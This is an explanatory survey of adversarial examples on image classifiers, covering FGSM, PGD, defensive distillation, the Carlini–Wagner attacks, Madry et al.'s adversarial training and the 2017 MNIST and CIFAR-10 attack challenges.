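# PGD attacks and adversarial training as the standard test of adversarial robustness, and how far they carry over to point clouds, spiking inputs and sensor fusion

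## Adversarial examples and how they were tested before 2017

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the model, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD), which also supplies the training data for a defence called adversarial training. They developed both methods mainly on image classifiers and have since applied them to laser scans, event cameras, spiking networks and systems that combine several sensors, where it is much less clear what counts as a small change. Most of the ingredients of PGD date from 2013 to 2016, when researchers proposed attacks and defences in a small group of papers but had no agreed way of testing either.

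### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The network returns the label with the highest probability. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

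Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, a list of how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The training algorithm moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, which computes this gradient, can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, with one entry per pixel. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, and a negative entry means that darkening it does. Nearly all the attacks of this period start from the input gradient.

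### Threat models, norms and scores

A threat model defines what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including the weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and has to query the model or attack a substitute. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

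The perturbation set S contains every change δ that the attacker may make to an input. Most papers define S as a norm ball, the set of all changes whose size under some norm is at most a budget ε. Three norms are used most often, and they can give very different sizes for the same change. One example is the change δ = (0.03, −0.03, 0, 0) to an image of four pixels with values between 0 and 1.

- The ℓ0 norm counts the altered entries, so its value here is 2.
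- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, 0.03.

If every pixel of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images, changes by 0.03, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of 0.84 and an ℓ0 norm of 784. A budget therefore means little unless the paper states which norm it uses. The paper also needs to state the pixel scale, because some papers use values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and 0.03 then becomes roughly 8.

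Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes an error, but the denominator varies. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly without an attack and 300 under attack. Its robust accuracy is 30%. The attack success rate is 67% among the 900 images it originally got right, or 70% among all 1,000 if the 100 it originally got wrong also count as successes.

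### From a slow search to a single step

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and showed them in deep image classifiers. They picked a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it while keeping all pixels in the valid range. That problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised

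c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, and searched for a value of the constant c that gave a small change with the wrong label. The method worked on every sample they tried, in every network. On AlexNet, a classifier for photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two steps on the 255-step scale.

Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial changes did. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read but still left 51% of them correctly classified. Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer between models. Digits altered to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in an even smaller one, while larger random noise caused no errors in it.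 Transfer makes black-box attacks practical because an attacker can build examples on their own model.

The search was slow, which was a problem for anyone who wanted to train on the examples it found. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single step, derived from an argument about linear models. A linear model computes a weighted sum w·x. If the attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. With ε = 0.03 and m = 0.1, four pixels move the sum by 0.012. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image move it by about 2.35, which in a logistic regression is enough to multiply the odds of a label by ten.

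Their claim was that neural networks, which designers build from nearly linear parts so that they train easily, behave closely enough to this for the same trick to work. Treating the loss J as linear around x gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights. If the gradient on the four-pixel image is (1.7, −0.2, 0, 0) and ε is 0.03, the change is the familiar (0.03, −0.03, 0, 0). The size of each gradient entry drops out and only its sign survives. The whole attack costs one backpropagation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST it produced an error rate of 89.4% in a maxout network, a strong architecture at the time, and 99.9% in a shallow softmax classifier.

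The linear explanation is open to doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by tracing the linear pieces that make up a network's function. It found that an input and its FGSM counterpart lie on different pieces, and that the function bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This undercuts the derivation, but the attack can still work because it requires only that the gradient's signs point roughly toward higher loss.

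FGSM's speed made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images generated afresh against the current model. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86% or higher. However, FGSM examples made for the original, undefended model caused a 19.6% error rate in the defended one, slightly more than examples computed on the defended model itself. An attacker with full access to the defended model can use those examples too, so FGSM was evidently not finding the worst change within the size limit.

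### Many small steps

An obvious remedy is to take several steps and recompute the gradient at each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with what they called the basic iterative method. Starting from the clean image x₀ = x, they repeated

xₖ₊₁ = Clip{ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)) }

where the clipping resets any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range. The step α was 1 on the 0–255 scale, and a budget of 16 allowed 20 steps, enough to reach the edge of the ball with a few to spare. PGD, as the field came to use it from 2017, is essentially this procedure started from random points inside the ball.

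They compared the methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, using a trained Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the rate of correct first guesses even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until ε = 32, and fell towards zero only as ε approached 128, by which point people could no longer recognise the images either. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so an attacker with more budget should never do worse and would normally do better. The plateau therefore suggests that FGSM was a weak attack. The iterated version did more damage at every budget below 48, with finer changes that left the picture intact. Many of the altered images still fooled the network after the researchers had printed them and photographed the prints with a phone.

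### Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence with impressive reported results in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They first trained a network with a softmax that divides all logits by a "temperature" T. They then relabelled the training set with this network's output probabilities, so a badly written 7 might be labelled "60% seven, 40% one". Next, they trained a second network of the same shape on these soft labels at the same temperature, and set T back to 1 for use after training. They expected a smoother model to react less to small changes in the input.

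They tested the defence against only one attack, the saliency-map method of *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which changes a few pixels by a large amount and is therefore an ℓ0 attack. The attack could change at most 112 features, and they ran it on 100 images from each data set, once for each of the nine wrong labels. At T = 100, its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also held against FGSM.

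The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence with a small change to the saliency-map attack. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than usual, to compensate for their division by T. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1, the softmax of such large numbers is almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. Its gradient is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient of the output fails. Researchers later called this kind of failure gradient masking. The version of the attack that works on logits also failed, because it gave irrelevant changes among very unlikely classes as much weight as changes that mattered. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax,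 simplified the rule for choosing pixels, and reached the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an undefended network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison favours it there, but the results show no sign that distillation protected the network.

A month later came a more general attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the search for the smallest change and treated the choice of objective as something to settle by experiment. For a target label t they minimised

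‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

where Z denotes the logits. The function f measures how far the target's logit lags behind its best rival. With κ = 0 it reaches zero as soon as the target draws level, after which only the size of the change is left to reduce, and a larger κ demands a more confident mistake. Since f never passes through the softmax, distillation cannot flatten it. They tried seven candidates for f. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, came out worst, and the gap in distortion between best and worst was about a factor of three. A change of variables kept pixels in range, and a binary search set c. The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions needed extra machinery, because neither norm suits gradient descent.

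The attack reached its target on 100% of images under all three norms, on both distilled and ordinary networks. With distillation, the mean ℓ2 change for randomly chosen targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a gain that Carlini and Wagner judged close to worthless. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST had no effect on the distance, even though it steadily reduced the success of the older attack. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The FGSM result of July 2016 was therefore correct as an observation, but it was not evidence of robustness.

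Under ℓ∞, the new attack had a much smaller advantage over iterated FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, iterated FGSM found smaller changes (0.0078 against 0.0092) and ran about ten times faster.

### Why the numbers did not compare

Set side by side, the main results of these years hardly share a unit.

| Work | Norm | Limit on the change | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | ℓ2, averaged per pixel | none; search for the smallest | distortion at which accuracy reaches 0% |
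| Goodfellow and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 0.25 on MNIST, 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 | error rate, any wrong label |
| Papernot and colleagues, distillation | ℓ0 | 112 features | share of chosen wrong labels reached |
| Kurakin and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 2 to 128 out of 255 | accuracy on all images |
| Carlini and Wagner, August 2016 | ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | none; search for the smallest | mean distance and success rate, chosen label |

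Some papers fixed a budget for the change and measured how often the model failed, while others measured the smallest change that caused a chosen failure. An attack's success rate also depended on its goal. FGSM caused errors on 89.4% of MNIST digits when any mistake counted, but Carlini and Wagner found that on their own MNIST network it produced a randomly chosen label only 42% of the time, at any budget. Papers also measured the size of a change differently. In a colour image, the saliency-map attack counted each altered colour channel, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted each altered pixel once.

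Differences in how attacks were implemented also added noise to test results. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016, revised up to 2018), Papernot, Faghri and colleagues offered shared code for the known attacks because a high score might reflect either a robust model or a weak implementation of the attack. They promised that high accuracy measured with the library would correspond to a robust model. Shared code does make two FGSM scores comparable, but the promise was too strong, because distilled networks withstood a correctly implemented FGSM and were still easy to break.

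Carlini and Wagner went further, asking designers to attack their own defence with a powerful method and to check that high-confidence examples built on an undefended model fail to transfer to the defended one. In their earlier short paper, they had also urged designers to work out why an attack fails before trusting that it does. Attacks can prove that a defence is weak, but they put only an upper bound on its robustness, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound. Mathematical proof could supply a lower bound, but every attempt by 2016 had needed approximations. In practice, the evidence for a defence was therefore about as good as the strongest attack anyone had tried on it, and the defence's own designers usually chose that attack.

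## The 2017 paper by Madry et al.

By early 2017 researchers had several attacks and defences, but no shared statement of what a robust classifier should achieve. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from such a statement and derived both an attack and a training method from it. The attack was close to the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues. The paper's new contributions were its emphasis on a single objective, a large experiment on how well the attack solves it, and two trained networks that withstood a much wider range of attacks than earlier networks had.

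### One objective for attack and defence

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss J small on average over inputs x and their labels y. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each input first:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. In the inner maximisation, the weights are fixed and the attacker finds the perturbation δ in S that raises the loss on one input the most. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible.

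The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out that in the min-max objective, the attacker moves second, knowing all the weights the defender has chosen. The objective therefore describes a white-box attack, and a model that does well on it should also withstand attackers who know less.

Earlier methods are rough solutions within this scheme. FGSM attempts the inner problem in a single step, and training on FGSM images uses that weak solution to attempt the outer one. Mądry and colleagues traced the formula back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onwards. Two other groups had applied a version of it to neural networks in 2015, but only with one-step attacks. One reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing with FGSM alone. That figure cannot reflect real robustness, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can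 turn any image into the same uniform grey.

The objective is attractive because a low value guarantees robustness to every attack within S. For example, if the loss is cross-entropy and its maximum over S is below the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, the correct label keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so no attack within S can alter the prediction. But the guarantee depends on the true maximum, which is hard to find because a neural network's loss as a function of δ can have many separate peaks. The objective's practical value therefore depended on how close a computationally feasible attack could get to the highest peak.

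### How PGD works

PGD attempts the inner problem with gradients. For an ℓ∞ ball of budget ε it runs as follows.

1. Pick a starting point x₀ at random inside the ball around the clean input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point, and move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. If the new point lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
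4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Start again from other random points if the computing budget allows, and keep the most damaging result.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the update

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) )

where Π denotes the projection. Under ℓ∞ the ball is a box, and the projection is the same coordinate-by-coordinate clipping as in the basic iterative method.

An input at (0.50, 0.50) with a budget of ε = 0.10 confines the attack to a box where each coordinate is between 0.40 and 0.60. In this example, the step size is 0.04, the random start is (0.53, 0.46), and the gradient's signs are (+, −) throughout. The first step leads to (0.57, 0.42), which is inside the box. The second leads to (0.61, 0.38), which is outside it in both coordinates, so projection moves the point to the corner at (0.60, 0.40). A third step would lead to (0.64, 0.36), and projection would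 move the point back to the same corner. Later steps would do the same unless one of the signs flips.

Repeating the gradient step helps when the loss curves. If the loss always rose steadily towards a corner, FGSM would reach that corner in one step. Suppose the input has a single coordinate and the loss after a change δ is δ(0.12 − δ), again with ε = 0.10. The slope is 0.12 − 2δ, which is positive at δ = 0, so FGSM moves straight to δ = 0.10. This overshoots the peak, and the loss there is only 0.0020. PGD with a step of 0.02, starting from zero, moves to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and the loss rises to 0.0020, 0.0032 and 0.0036. At 0.06 the slope is zero, the sign of zero is zero, and the attack stops at the maximum.

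That example has convenient numbers. With a step of 0.04, PGD would move from 0 to 0.04 and then to 0.08, where the slope is negative, and then alternate between those two points with a loss of 0.0032. The step size therefore matters, and so does the number of steps, because the attack must be able to cross the ball. In some of their tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5·ε/100, so that an attack starting anywhere in the ball could reach its edge and still move along it.

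Using only the sign of the gradient makes the step size easier to choose, because every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α regardless of how steep the loss is. Under the ℓ2 norm, Mądry and colleagues instead stepped along the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length. The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly misleading in both cases. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at the Swiss university EPFL, notes that an attack that increases the loss performs ascent, and that the version practitioners use is repeated FGSM with projection. Mądry and colleagues justified the word "descent" by treating the attack as descent on the negative of the loss.

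The random start lets repeated runs explore different parts of the ball. It also matters in training. According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a network trained against attacks that always begin at the clean input can end up with a loss that is nearly flat at that input and steep a short distance away. An attack starting there would then get a poor direction for its first step.

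### The conjecture that PGD is universal

To find out how good PGD's solutions were, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained against PGD. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower on the networks trained against PGD.

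The runs appeared to end at many separate peaks of similar height. The distances between end points were close to those between random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that a network that resists PGD will resist every attack that relies on gradients of the loss. They allowed that isolated, much higher peaks in the loss might exist, and argued only that gradient methods would have trouble finding them. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though an attacker with unlimited power could.

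The experiment supports a narrower claim than the conjecture. It covered ten images and used the same algorithm and loss in every run. It shows that PGD's result hardly depends on where it starts, but a different algorithm could still reach a higher loss from the same points. The other attacks in the paper's tests do not rule this out, since its version of the Carlini–Wagner attack was also PGD, with a different loss.

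Theory has explained the clustering only in part. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proved that, for networks with random initial weights, projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum in a reasonable number of steps. It also found that the local maxima lie closer together when the inputs are on a smaller scale, which would help explain their similar losses. These results are for untrained networks and may not carry over to trained ones.

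Later experiments count against the strict form of the conjecture. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) found that PGD sometimes fails even on linear classifiers. Over a million trials with three classes and two restarts, it succeeded 96.16% of the time. In a linear model, each wrong class has its own direction, and a run can head towards a class that it cannot reach within the ball. An attack that devotes one restart to each wrong class always finds the best change for such a model, provided that S is convex. This attack also uses only gradients, so PGD's failures come from what it maximises rather than from its limited information. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) found that an attack combining the current gradient with earlier search directions outperformed a strengthened version of PGD on neural networks. PGD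 tended to keep moving towards the same local peak, while the other attack searched more widely.

A higher loss also does not always mean an error. Cevher gives an example with four classes in which the correct label is "dog". If the network assigns probabilities of 0.49 to dog and 0.51 to cat, it makes a mistake, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.71. If it assigns 0.26 to dog, 0.24 to cat and 0.25 to each of the others, it is still right, but the loss is 1.35. An attacker who maximises the loss would prefer the second outcome, even though the attack fails.

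*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) builds on this. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in the min-max objective, where the attacker maximises the same J that the defender minimises. In the alternative that Cevher presents, the attacker tries each wrong class in turn and maximises its logit minus the correct class's logit, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. His CIFAR-10 results suggest that the flaw is real but has little effect on accuracy. Under a strengthened form of PGD, the best accuracy was 45.27% for the new training method and 44.36% for standard PGD training, and the new method used twice as many attack steps during training.

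### Training against the attack

PGD supplies an approximate solution to the inner problem, but the defender still has to adjust the weights. That requires the gradient of the worst-case loss

φ(θ) = max_{δ ∈ S} J(θ, x + δ, y)

with respect to θ. It is not obvious how to compute this, because the worst change δ itself depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1966, gives a simple answer under certain conditions. The set S must be closed and bounded, which a norm ball is. The loss must be differentiable in θ, with a gradient that varies continuously, and there must be a single best change δ*. In that case

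∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ J(θ, x + δ*, y).

The defender can find the worst change δ*, hold it fixed, and compute an ordinary gradient as if x + δ* were a normal training image. A small update to the weights will shift δ* slightly, but near a maximum such a shift has almost no effect on the loss.

For each small batch of images, the training algorithm runs PGD against the current network, replaces the images with the results, and updates the weights on those. Goodfellow and colleagues had given equal weight to the losses on clean and altered images, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on altered images alone. They ran PGD only once per image in each batch, because the image gets a new random start the next time it is used. With seven attack steps, every update takes eight backpropagations instead of one. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust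 Deep Learning*, gave this extra computation as their reason for updating the attack and the weights together instead.

The conditions of the theorem do not strictly hold for neural networks. One reason is that most image classifiers are not smooth. They contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and max-pooling units, which keep the largest value in a small patch. Both have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on a kink, so the kinks should not matter in practice.

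A more serious problem is that PGD finds a local maximum, which is not necessarily the global one. Madry et al. responded by considering a smaller set S′ around that local maximum, within which it is the best change available. The theorem then applies to an attacker confined to S′, so training makes progress against the example PGD found, but not necessarily against the worst change in S. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the gradient at a suboptimal inner solution is zero, so the outer step cannot change the model at all. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports from experience that training works better the more thoroughly the attack solves the inner problem, which is the practical argument for using a strong attack.

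The uniqueness condition also matters. In an appendix corollary, Mądry and colleagues omitted it and claimed that the negative gradient at any maximiser, if nonzero, is a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that this is false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, and Cevher's lecture contains a one-line counterexample. If the loss is θ·δ, with δ between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is |θ|.

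At θ = 2, the only change that maximises the loss is δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, the correct slope of |θ|, so the theorem holds. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so all of them are maximisers. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is again 1, and following the corollary means lowering θ. But |θ| is already at its minimum, so any step increases it, however small the learning rate. The mistake in the original proof was to infer that the worst-case loss falls in the direction opposite the gradient because it rises along the gradient. When several changes maximise the loss, the worst-case loss can rise in both directions, because lowering the loss for one change may raise it for another.

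Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but the many peaks of nearly equal height in the 100,000-start experiment suggest that near-ties are common, so an update that weakens one adversarial example could strengthen another. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that uses several maximisers to find a direction that does lower the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. Ordinary PGD training did better, however, on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. Latorre and colleagues said current theory could not explain why.

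The evidence for PGD training is therefore experimental. Mądry and colleagues tracked the loss on PGD examples during training and saw it fall steadily on both data sets. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* includes a small version of the experiment that readers can run on MNIST at ε = 0.1. After ten passes through the data, a network trained normally misclassified 71% of PGD examples, while the same network trained against PGD misclassified 2.8%.

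### Network size

A network can only reach a low worst-case loss if it can represent a decision boundary that separates the classes even after the inputs are perturbed. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the boxes of allowed changes around them, and a boundary that avoids every box has to be more complicated. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robust classification to need larger networks than ordinary classification.

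On MNIST, Madry et al. started with a network that had 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks learned to classify the digits under ordinary training, but when trained against PGD at ε = 0.3, they gave every image the same label. The loss on PGD examples fell as the networks grew.

On CIFAR-10, Madry et al. compared a standard ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, with a version whose layers were ten times wider. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. The last column shows accuracy under PGD with 20 steps.

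| Training | Network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Against FGSM | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Against PGD | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained against FGSM were more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that a network can learn to recognise them and infer the correct label from them, an effect known as label leaking. PGD's changes do not follow that pattern, and the same networks misclassified every image under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have given one network a robust accuracy of 95.1%, when its accuracy under PGD was 0%. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear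 that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

The effect of width is less clear than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Under PGD training, the wide network was 7.9 points more accurate than the standard one on clean images but only 2.1 points more accurate under attack. The average loss on the PGD examples used in training was 1.11 for the standard network and 0.0218 for the wide one, a loss that corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct label. With its extra capacity, the wide network had fitted the adversarial training examples almost perfectly, but its resistance generalised poorly, and it failed on more than half of new images under attack.

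### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For the main MNIST experiment, Madry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. They trained it against PGD with ε = 0.3, 40 steps and a step size of 0.01. Its accuracy on clean digits was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the same network under ordinary training. FGSM lowered accuracy to 95.6% for the adversarially trained network and to 6.4% for the ordinarily trained one.

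Madry et al. then made PGD stronger in stages. A single run left accuracy at 93.2% with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100. Twenty restarts lowered these figures to 90.4% and 89.3%, the second being the lowest they listed. PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss was weaker, leaving accuracy at 94.0%. These results qualify the finding that restarts make little difference. Different starts may reach similar losses, but near the point where the label changes, a slightly higher loss is enough to cause an error. Extra steps may have helped partly because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the interval it may move in is 0.6 wide.

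For CIFAR-10, the wide ResNet was trained with ε = 8 and 7 steps of size 2. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, 7.9 points below that of the normally trained wide network. Accuracy fell to 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, as in training, and to 45.8% with 20 steps. Other settings did not reduce it much further, and PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss gave 46.8%. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

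Attackers without access to the weights did much less damage, especially when they did not reproduce the defence. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 86.0% accuracy on PGD images built on an ordinarily trained copy, barely below its accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy was 64.2% on images built on a separate copy that was also trained against PGD.

Madry and colleagues published both networks and invited others to attack them. Stronger attacks later lowered the accuracy of both, but neither collapsed the way defensive distillation had.

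The MNIST network was also an early example of how closely a defence can fit its threat model. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for every pixel below a threshold, so it ignores any change that leaves the pixel below it. This works well on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white and a shift of 0.3 does not turn one into the other. The network learned these filters during adversarial training, and they were only part of the defence. When the group built similar features into a network by hand and left out the adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

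The thresholds had side effects. Accuracy dropped sharply once ε rose slightly above 0.3. Under the ℓ2 norm, however, the model seemed very robust. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white and produce some images that would mislead a person. An earlier version of the paper presented this as significant resistance to ℓ2 attacks. In the later version, Mądry and colleagues reported that the model was considerably more brittle against an attack that uses only the network's decisions and no gradients. They suggested that the threshold filters were masking the gradient, since a filter that outputs zero over a range of pixel values has no slope there for PGD to follow. PGD had greatly overestimated the ℓ2 robustness of the model used to make the case for PGD, although that model was still more robust under ℓ2 than an ordinary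 one.

### What the recipe assumes about the data

The min-max objective is not specific to images, since S can be any set of changes. Mądry and colleagues left the definition of S open, choosing the ℓ∞ ball as a natural starting point and calling for work on fuller notions of similarity between images. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes the set that matters, all images that a person would consider much the same, as extremely hard to characterise. PGD in its usual form, however, relies on four assumptions, and applying it to other kinds of data tests each of them.

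The norm ball is meant to contain inputs that look the same as the original, but even for images it does so only roughly. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change many pixel values by far more than 8 out of 255, although nobody would notice, so the ball leaves out harmless changes. It can also include harmful ones, as with the grey images at a budget of 0.5. At small budgets, an image researcher can at least look at the results and check that the label still applies. This check is difficult for data that people do not normally look at, so the choice of norm needs some other justification.

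PGD also depends on informative gradients. Each step uses the sign of the gradient at the current point, so the attack stalls where the loss is flat and moves in the wrong direction where the gradient is misleading. This can happen even when nobody meant to hide the gradient, as with the MNIST network. The risk is greater for models that contain steps, counts or other operations with no useful derivative. The attacker then has to approximate the gradient, and the attack may fail only because the approximation is poor.

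PGD uses the same budget ε and step size α for every coordinate. This makes sense when all coordinates share a scale, as pixels do because they all measure brightness over the same range. But if an input combines brightness between 0 and 1 with distance in metres, a change of 0.03 is a faint shift in shade for the first and a displacement of three centimetres for the second. Rescaling the inputs does not solve this, because the choice of scaling factors also determines how much the attacker may change each kind of measurement.

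Finally, the ℓ∞ ball is a box, so the projection clips each coordinate separately, and the attacker can change each pixel independently of the others. Someone who alters an image file has this freedom, but someone who has to act on the scene in front of a sensor usually does not, because moving or reshaping an object changes many measurements together. In that setting, the attacker could not produce most of the points in the box, and some changes the attacker could easily make lie outside it.

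## How PGD became the default test, 2018–2019

Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that a network able to resist PGD would resist every gradient-based attack. Over the next two years, other researchers tested this by attacking the two published networks and by using PGD against rival defences. PGD did well enough in both kinds of test that by early 2019 several of the field's best-known researchers were advising designers of ℓ∞ defences to start with it.

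### The public challenges

Mądry's group opened an attack contest for MNIST in June 2017 and one for CIFAR-10 in July. *mnist challenge* (2017) asked entrants to attack a single adversarially trained network. They received its architecture and training code but not its weights, so they had to build adversarial examples on their own networks and hope these would transfer to the secret one. Each entry was a file of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel altered by more than 0.3. The organisers checked the file, ran the secret network on it and published the resulting accuracy. They had also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so that any later swap of the network would be detectable. *cifar10 challenge* (2017) used the same format with a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

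The best black-box entry for MNIST used AdvGAN, which trains a second neural network to produce the perturbations, and left the target network with 92.76% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, no entry beat the organisers' own PGD attack on a public copy of the network, which left 63.39%. The organisers then released the weights and opened white-box leaderboards.

| White-box attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
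| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one run | 92.52% (100 steps) | 47.04% (20 steps) |
| PGD with random restarts | 89.62% (50 restarts) | 45.21% (10 restarts) |
| Best entry | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (by August 2018) |

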